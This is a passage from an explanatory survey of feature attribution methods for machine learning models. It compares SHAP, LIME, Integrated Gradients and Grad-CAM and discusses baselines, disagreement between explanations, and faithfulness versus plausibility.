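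An exact calculation needs the value of all 2<sup>n</sup> subsets of the n features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as generally infeasible for more than twenty features. Kernel SHAP samples subsets, so its estimates vary from run to run, as LIME's do. For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### Filling in the unknown features

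The uniqueness theorem holds for a given value function but does not determine which function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe several versions of Shapley values in use that give very different scores for the same prediction. The versions differ mainly in how they replace the values of hidden features. When the software hides the applicant's debt, it can draw replacement debts from all applicants or only from those with her income.

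Independent fill-in, also called marginal or interventional, draws the hidden features from all applicants, so *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>, *X*<sub>rest</sub>)], where *X*<sub>rest</sub> are the hidden features of a random applicant. Conditional fill-in, also called observational, draws them only from applicants who share the known values. The two agree if the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but, because it is hard to compute, approximate it with the independent one.

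An example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the results can differ. To adapt it to loans, suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a permanent job and 0 to the rest, and half of all applicants have one. The file also records whether the applicant has a company pension. The model ignores this, but in the data everyone with a permanent job has a pension and nobody else does. An applicant who has a permanent job and a pension gets a score of 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

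| Fill-in | Permanent job (used by the model) | Pension (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under conditional fill-in, knowing about the pension is as informative as knowing about the job, so the two share the credit. Features that are only partly correlated share only part of the credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub>, in which every feature averages 0, and explains an input where every feature is 1. Independent fill-in gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 however the features are correlated. If *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> have a correlation of 0.8 and the data follow a normal distribution, conditional fill-in gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

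Janzing and colleagues argue that independent fill-in is correct in principle, which makes Lundberg and Lee's approximation better than the definition it approximates. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so the relevant question is what the program would return if someone set one input by hand and left the others alone. Setting the pension field by hand would not change the output, so by their reasoning its score should be zero. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

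The objection to independent fill-in is that it tests the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one with a company pension and no permanent job. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they are included in the average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious fault, but also finds one in the conditional version, which requires a second model of how the features relate to each other.

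That second model can strongly affect the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the simplest approach, which averages over the people in the training data who match the known values. If an applicant's exact income, debt and age each occur only once in the data, any one of them identifies her, so all three get the same score no matter how the classifier uses them. They tested the approach on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The approach gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features had identical scores. Counting people with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

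Credit for an unused feature can still be informative. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes that reveal it, independent fill-in gives ethnicity a score of zero, whereas conditional fill-in can expose the link between the two. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional fill-in gives body mass index some of the credit, although the model does not use it.

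Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. Independent fill-in is "true to the model" and conditional fill-in is "true to the data". They support this with two tests. In the first, they trained a linear model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the independent ranking than with the conditional one. This is to be expected, because for a linear model, independent Shapley values measure exactly how much the output changes when one feature moves to its average. A real applicant also usually can't change one feature while everything related to it stays the same.

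Their second test, on scientific discovery, used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest, so it can miss the gene that matters. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40. Another way to spread credit over correlated genes was to replace Lasso with Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over them. This required no change to how the values of removed genes were filled in.

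Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both for four prediction tasks based on US census data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the independent version and describes it as widely used. A reader of a SHAP chart needs to know which version produced it, because only the independent version guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model ignores.

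### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients compares the input *x* with a single baseline *x*′, for example a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up the derivatives on the way. The score of feature *i* is

IG<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>′) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

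where *F* is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line, so the score is the distance the feature has moved times its average effect per unit.

This solves the saturation problem of plain gradient maps. In the earlier example, the dog score rises with the contrast of the dog's ear until the contrast reaches 1. The ear in the photograph has a contrast of 2, where the derivative is zero. Along the path from a baseline contrast of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives the ear an importance of 1, which is the full amount it adds to the dog score.

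Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Each step takes one gradient calculation, however many features there are. By contrast, estimating Shapley values for a 100 by 100 pixel image would take 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering of the pixels.

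Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first number is always the smaller along this line, so only changes in it affect the output, and it gets the full score of 1. The Shapley calculation switches the features on one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. Neither feature raises the output alone, and whichever comes second raises it to 1, so each gets ½. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

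### Completeness and linearity

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline:

Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

If the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces *F*(*x*′). Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, and so does SHAP, as the −0.05 and −0.25 in the credit example show. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of −0.25 represents a decrease of 0.25 in the model's output, whereas a value of 0.25 on a Grad-CAM map has no unit. Completeness also lets us check the arithmetic. If the scores from Integrated Gradients do not add up to roughly the right total, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps.

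Linearity requires that if a model is *a* × *f*<sub>1</sub> + *b* × *f*<sub>2</sub>, each feature's score is *a* times its score for *f*<sub>1</sub> plus *b* times its score for *f*<sub>2</sub>. If a bank averages the outputs of two credit models, for instance, income's score for the combined model must be the average of its scores for the two. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a related definition for models that add up a separate function of each feature, which requires each feature's score to be the same as if its function were the whole model. Conditional fill-in can violate this. In Chen and colleagues' example, *x*<sub>2</sub> would score 2 if the model were 2*x*<sub>2</sub> alone, but it scores 2.4 as part of the sum.

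These properties narrow the options a great deal. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that if a method has these properties and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores for a nearly linear model must be close to the derivative times the distance from the baseline. They consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. The properties also don't guarantee a useful answer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds when a feature changes.

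### The choice of baseline

Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so changing the baseline can change every score. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent fill-in then multiply each feature's weight by its difference from the baseline value. If the baseline is the average applicant, who earns $35,000, income gets a score of +0.05. If the baseline is the average successful applicant, who earns $50,000, income gets −0.10. Both scores are correct, because the first measures how income affects her result relative to a typical applicant's, and the second measures its effect relative to people who got a loan.

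Integrated Gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature that equals its baseline value, because the factor *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>′ is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if the network relies on it. For example, if a network recognises a dog by its black nose, the blackest part of the nose is blank on the map. With a white baseline, the nose can have a nonzero score, but white fur scores zero.

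Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. They note that an image of random noise would also qualify, but that a black image may show edges more cleanly. For tabular data, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against setting every feature to zero, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Nobody has a height of zero, for example, so that baseline compares a patient with someone who could not exist. Using the average instead gives a patient of average height a height score of zero, even if the model relies heavily on height.

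Another option is to compute Integrated Gradients from many baselines, such as a sample of training images, and average the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this under the names Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score, since most of the sampled images have a different colour there. The scores still depend on which images are sampled.

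### From scores to heat maps

All three algorithms produce a heat map when the features are parts of an image. In the earlier picture of a dog on a lawn, the dog score is 0.9 with both regions visible, 0.8 with the dog alone, 0.2 with the lawn alone and 0.1 with neither. The dog's Shapley value is the average of 0.8 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.2, which is 0.7. The lawn's is 0.1. LIME gives the same numbers at any kernel width, because each region's effect here does not depend on whether the other is visible. The heat map colours the dog region by 0.7 and the lawn by 0.1.

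LIME does the same for the patches of a real photograph. In Ribeiro and colleagues' picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Inception gave "electric guitar" the highest probability (0.32), followed by "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both instruments have. Kernel SHAP can use the same patches with its own weights.

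Integrated Gradients scores every colour value of every pixel, and the software adds up each pixel's three scores before drawing the map. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a network that grades eye damage caused by diabetes, showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red on a grey image of the retina. The edges of the lesions were green and their interiors red, which means the edges raised the network's score for the grade and the interiors lowered it.

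## Do heat maps and feature scores say the same about the same decision?

A heat map and a bar chart can display the same numbers, as LIME's coloured words and bars do. In practice, people usually get a heat map for a picture and a bar chart for a table, each from a different algorithm. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), people usually use Grad-CAM and related methods to show which regions influence a prediction most, and Shapley methods to put a number on each feature's contribution. The table compares a typical example of each.

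| | Grad-CAM heat map of a photograph | SHAP chart for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cell of a coarse grid | Named quantity, such as debt |
| Sign | Negative values removed | Kept |
| Question answered | Where did the network find patterns that raise the class score? | How far did each quantity move the score from the baseline score? |
| Left out | Which property of the region mattered, and any evidence against the class | How the quantities work together, and the bank's threshold |
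| What the reader must supply | A name for the highlighted thing and a guess at the relevant property | Knowledge of the baseline and of how the bank defined each feature |

A red patch over a husky's face shows only which part of the image mattered to the decision. The classifier may have responded to the blue eyes, the fur pattern or the outline of the ears, and the map could look the same in each case. A viewer is likely to assume that the classifier used whatever she would have used herself. To find out which property it used, a developer would have to change one at a time, for instance by recolouring the eyes, and run the classifier again.

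A feature score for debt shows whether debt counted for or against the applicant, but its rank among the scores depends on how the bank divided up the data. The refused applicant's scores were −0.20 for payment history, −0.12 for debt and +0.04 for income. Suppose the bank had stored her payment history as three features, which the model adds up, with scores of −0.08, −0.07 and −0.05. Debt would then be at the top of the chart, although the model would treat her the same as before.

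Even grouping a feature's numerical values into bands can change the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME before and after such a change and found that SHAP's scores changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. SHAP's scores are complete, so any change in the model's output has to be spread across the features. A LIME coefficient can stay the same while the linear model's constant term absorbs the change. But LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeats of the same calculation.

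### One photograph, two explanations

In this invented example, a photograph shows a dog and a cat on a lawn, and a network labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.70. To compute region-level SHAP scores, the software divides the picture into four regions and paints different combinations of them grey. With all four grey, the probability of "dog" is 0.10. Grad-CAM needs no regions, but the software can average its map over the same four to compare it with the SHAP scores.

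| Region | Region-level SHAP | Grad-CAM, average over the region |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | +0.50 | 0.8 |
| Dog's body | +0.15 | 0.3 |
| Lawn | +0.05 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.10 | 0 |

Both methods rank the dog's head as most important and its body second, but they differ on the cat. Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values, so its map shows the cat as no more relevant than the lawn. In the SHAP scores, the cat lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.10. Some of this difference arises because Grad-CAM normally explains the raw score for "dog", whereas SHAP here explains the probability, which also falls when the score for "cat" rises.

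The lawn's +0.05 may mean that the network associates grass with dogs, or that the grey paint itself affected the network's output. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it doesn't hide any part of the image. Its map can also show that the muzzle mattered more than the ears, which SHAP can't show here because it scores the head as one unit.

### A scan and a patient record

Some classifiers use both an image and a table. One might estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a record of the patient's age, oxygen level and smoking. For one patient it gives 0.80, compared with an average of 0.20. Her doctor sees a Grad-CAM map with a red area low in the right lung, and a SHAP chart in which low oxygen has the longest bar.

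The doctor cannot tell from these displays whether the scan or the oxygen level mattered more. Software often stretches the colours to fill the whole range, so even a scan that hardly affected the result can have a bright red patch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that scores for pixels are not directly comparable with scores for quantities such as age unless the maker states how the pixels were grouped.

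One solution is to treat the whole scan as one feature and the whole record as another. Suppose the average output is 0.50 when only the scan is known and 0.40 when only the record is known. The scan then adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The record's value is 0.25, and the two values add up to the 0.60 rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

To hide the scan in this calculation, the software has to replace it with another, and pairing a child's X-ray with an 80-year-old's record creates a patient who could not exist. If the network combines the scan and the record before its last layers, a change in the recorded oxygen level can also change the heat map for the same X-ray.

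### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at three American companies what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw values, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy contributed positively in one explanation and negatively in another.

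Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the *k* features whose scores are largest in absolute value. Feature agreement is the fraction of these features that two explanations share, |*T*<sub>a</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>b</sub>| / *k*, where *T*<sub>a</sub> and *T*<sub>b</sub> are the explanations' sets of top *k* features. For example, suppose a second method gives the refused applicant −0.18 for debt, −0.10 for payment history and −0.02 for income. With *k* = 3, the two explanations compare as follows.

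| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-*k* lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

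They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on German credit applications, news sentences, ImageNet photographs, and criminal records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. On the COMPAS data, with a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, partly because COMPAS has seven features and *k* was 5, so two lists chosen at random would agree on 71% of their entries on average.

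The methods disagreed more on the news sentences, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may matter, since LIME and Kernel SHAP scored regions and the gradient methods scored pixels. But the algorithms differed too. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs for partly hidden images, so some agreement between them is expected.

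Newer studies compare Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP directly. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, measured the overlap between two methods as the area highlighted by both divided by the area highlighted by either.

| Pair | Mean overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 |
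| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The average overlap was 0.58, which means that two highlighted regions of equal size would share about 73% of their area. The methods disagreed sharply on some images. In one, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely. The overlap for that image was 0.29, low enough for the proposed system to send the case to a person.

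*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) also found low agreement when it applied the same three methods to a chest X-ray classifier and compared their highest-scoring pixels. On 921 X-rays with marked abnormalities, all three methods often missed the marked area. This doesn't show which method was right about the classifier, because the classifier may have relied on something outside that area.

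### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues also showed five pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half of them from the earlier interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was offered and gradient-times-input only 7%. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. About a third of participants' reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

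Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. If a network relies on race, an explanation that gives race a high score may look wrong to someone who expects prior convictions to matter most. One participant, however, treated a high score for age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method or the easiest to implement. Five had no clear way of deciding, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The often-repeated figure of 86% who rely on rules of thumb or don't know what to do therefore represents 12 people.

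### One class or a contrast between classes

Two heat maps can also differ because they explain different aspects of a decision. Given a photograph of a husky, someone may want to know why the network predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it predicted any kind of dog. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies heat maps by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise if the map explains one class or group, and contrastive if it explains why the network predicted one rather than another. Granularity is the level of detail, from a single class such as "sports car" to a group such as "car".

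An existing algorithm can answer each question if it explains a suitable combination of class scores.

| Question | Reference frame | Score to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Why sports car? | Pointwise | Sports car |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Contrastive | Sports car minus convertible |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Contrastive | Sports car minus the sum of the other cars |
| Why car? | Pointwise | Sum of all cars |
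| Why car and not truck? | Contrastive | Sum of all cars minus the sum of all trucks |

A contrastive Grad-CAM map uses the derivatives of the difference between two class scores and keeps negative values instead of setting them to zero. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so the result equals one class's map minus the other's, provided neither has been cut off at zero. Suppose a husky's head has a value of 0.6 for both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while its fur has 0.5 for "husky" and 0.1 for "shih-tzu". The contrastive map gives the fur 0.4 and the head 0, because the head supports "dog" but doesn't help to tell the breeds apart.

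A loan decision has only two classes, so this ambiguity hardly arises. The probability of repayment depends only on the difference between the scores for "will repay" and "will default", so explaining one class also contrasts it with the other. A SHAP chart also contrasts the applicant with the baseline.

Elisha and colleagues tested heat maps on images from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC, using two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 10%, from 10% to 90%, and recorded how the class probabilities changed. For example, if a map correctly explains why an image shows a sports car and not a convertible, removing its top pixels should lower the probability of "sports car" relative to "convertible". They defined a metric for each of four questions, and the table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better.

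| Method | Class against class | Class against its group | One group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25 | 5.4 | 46 | 36 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 | 4.5 | 43 | 33 |
| Score-CAM | 22 | 4.4 | 42 | 32 |
| SHAP | 16 | 3.3 | 33 | 27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13 | 2.7 | 28 | 24 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four metrics for every network and dataset. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop it. It came third on an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older metric is flawed, which assumes that their method should have come first. They count ten methods by adding the five for each type of network, so Iterated Integrated Attributions is counted twice.

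This test used a gradient-based version of SHAP that scores pixels, so its low results do not apply to region-level SHAP. Each column uses a different formula, so the numbers cannot be compared across columns, and the higher numbers in the group columns do not support Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, so the experiment gives little reason to use different algorithms for different questions, though the choice of which score to explain still matters.

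### How much of the disagreement is error?

Two explanations of the same decision can differ and both be correct. In the earlier linear credit model, every $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, and the average income is $35,000. For an applicant who earns $35,000, a plain gradient gives income a value of 0.01 per $1,000, while SHAP gives it zero. The gradient measures how much her score would change if her income changed, and SHAP measures how much her income raises or lowers her score compared with an average income.

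The same distinction explains much of the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, since both measure sensitivity to small changes. Gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both multiply derivatives by a distance or a value. Pairs that mixed the two approaches disagreed. Sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than usual. They didn't try to measure how much each cause contributed to the disagreement.

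*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between feature-based explanations to two choices: how they fill in hidden features and how they assign the joint effects of several features. It then looks for groups of inputs for which the explanations agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a way to check a particular conflict:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same units.
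2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in hidden features.
3. Run each method with more samples or steps to estimate its numerical error.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if all of these match.

By this standard, a gradient map and Kernel SHAP can conflict without either being wrong. But when two answers differ because of their settings, one can still be better than the other. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a network that finds flooded areas in radar images by altering patches and recording the effect. Changing the size or shape of the patches, or what replaced them, sometimes produced contradictory maps from the same method. Calm water appears dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value to remove information may instead make the patch look like water. The result would then mislead someone who wants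 to know whether the network relied on that patch, even if the arithmetic was correct.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, accepts that different methods measure different things and argues that this makes it more important to use several. It compares calling an explanation stable without naming the method to calling a result statistically significant without naming the test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train the classifier so that explanation methods agree more about it. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since two methods with the same fault will give the same wrong answer.

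### Saliency cards

Checking a disagreement requires information that users often lack. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard summary for each attribution method, based on a review of 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations. A card describes ten attributes in three groups:

- **Methodology:** whether repeated runs give the same result, how much the settings matter, what access to the model the method needs, how much computing it takes, and how easy its output is to understand without knowing the algorithm.
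- **Sensitivity:** whether the attribution responds properly to changes in the input, the class being explained and the model.
- **Perceptibility:** whether the map highlights few unnecessary features, and whether what people see in it matches the numbers.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people. Eight had used such methods and had typically chosen them because they were popular. With the cards, the interviewees could say which attributes mattered for their work, and their needs conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlighted few features, because colleagues had to interpret long protein sequences. A developer of attribution methods preferred to see every feature that influenced the prediction, to avoid missing a spurious one.

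The radiologist in the group worried that a software vendor might leave settings at their defaults. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, so Integrated Gradients with the common black baseline could mark the fracture as unimportant. Users would learn from a card that the baseline matters, but the vendor would still have to state which baseline it used for a given map. The interviewers recorded people's preferences but did not test whether the cards led them to better choices.

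## What criteria have been proposed for a good explanation?

A saliency card lists the attributes of an explanation method but doesn't specify which ones make an explanation good. Philosophers have tried to define what an explanation is, and psychologists have studied which explanations people prefer. Computer scientists have added other criteria, most importantly that an explanation should accurately reflect the model.

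### Causes and contrasts

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation cites causes that, if changed, would change the outcome. Miller (2017) calls such theories interventionist in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical and psychological literature on explanation. In these theories, one event causes another if intervening on the first alone would change the second.

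Anyone with access to a classifier can carry out such an intervention. If a bank employee lowers the debt in an applicant's file, runs the model again and gets a different score, the recorded debt is a cause of the score. This does not show that the applicant's debt would cause her to default, because the employee changed the file and not her finances. The criterion also rules out the company pension in the earlier example, because the model ignored it.

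Most models use many features, and each makes some difference to some scores. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and thinks a good answer depends on the questioner's interests and the alternative she has in mind. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

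Miller also describes how the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast. The refused loan applicant could ask about any of them.

| Contrast | Question |
|---|---|
| Between outcomes | Why did the bank refuse me and not give me the loan? |
| Between people | Why did the bank refuse me when it gave my brother a loan? |
| Between times | Why did the bank refuse me now when it gave me a loan last year? |

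Suppose her brother has the same income and debt but has never missed a payment. Then her debt doesn't help answer the second question, even though it scores −0.12 in her SHAP chart. The chart compares her with the average applicant, whom she may not have asked about. The bank could answer her question by using her brother's file as the baseline, which would give debt a score of zero.

Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every why-question has a foil. In their view, people who are merely curious often want to know the whole chain of causes, while people who ask for a contrast have usually been surprised by something.

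### What people prefer

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and argues that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. He draws four main findings from the literature: people want contrastive explanations, they expect only a selection of the causes, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and they treat explaining as a social exchange.

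People tend to explain an event by its unusual causes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Similarly, when SHAP's baseline is the average applicant, an applicant's unusual values tend to get the large scores.

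Miller illustrates the limits of probabilities as explanations with a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. She will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, because this doesn't tell her what went wrong with her own answers. A loan applicant might react the same way if the bank told her that people with her level of debt often default.

The social finding is the hardest to apply to a heat map or bar chart. A person explaining something takes account of what the listener already knows and can answer further questions, while a printed chart is the same for everyone.

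People also don't always prefer the explanation that is most likely to be true. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall that Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred pregnancy, which explains all three, to a combination of three separate causes. This preference could be sensible, since three independent causes rarely coincide. Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which some participants learned how common each disease was, and the combination was more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause became weaker but did not disappear, and participants chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

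Miller limits the review to everyday explanations of particular events, and most of the experiments concern human behaviour, illnesses or physical events, not classifiers. A developer looking for a fault in a model may want the long list of causes that these participants would have disliked.

### An underspecified goal

Computer scientists call a model interpretable if people can understand it, but in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found no agreement on what this means. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data does not measure everything they want from a model. They may want to trust it, learn about causes, know whether it will work under new conditions, get information for their own decisions or check that it is fair.

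These aims call for different criteria. If trust only means expecting accurate predictions, a good test result is enough without an explanation. But a police force might trust a model to forecast recorded crime accurately and still worry that it reproduces racial bias in the records.

Lipton also discusses a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as less at risk, which was correct for the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been useful because it would have looked wrong to a doctor.

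Lipton asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it. He warns that developers who try to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading explanations. People also give such explanations, as when a university says it chose students for "leadership" or "originality" but the real reason was race or gender.

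### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two criteria that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, developers can train a second model to explain a classifier's decisions by imitating explanations that people have written. Its explanations may be convincing, but nothing ensures that they describe how the classifier reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who uses a model to predict reoffending, because she will wrongly believe that she knows how the model reached its prediction.

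An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions whose maps highlight punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but none of the maps would show what the classifier had relied on.

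People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since they would already have to know how the model works. Comparing a heat map with regions that experts have marked, as in the chest X-ray study, has the same problem.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is worth pursuing for its own sake. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the goal is to get a person to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as a goal of the explainer rather than a property of a good explanation, and its pursuit in AI as an ethical issue. In the loan example, the bank would benefit if the applicant accepted the refusal, but it is in her interest to find out whether it was a mistake.

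Faithfulness is easy to describe but hard to define, because there is no standard way to say what a model's reasoning is or to compare it with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
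3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Two of these assumptions fail in the earlier examples of credit models. Where permanent jobs and company pensions always occur together, a model that uses only the job and one that uses only the pension make the same prediction for every real applicant, but they rely on different features. The third assumption fails for the model in which income raised the score on its own but lowered it once the debt was known.

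Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be inaccurate for some inputs, and critics will always be able to find a counterexample. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. They leave to future research how to measure faithfulness and what threshold counts as enough.

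### Twelve properties

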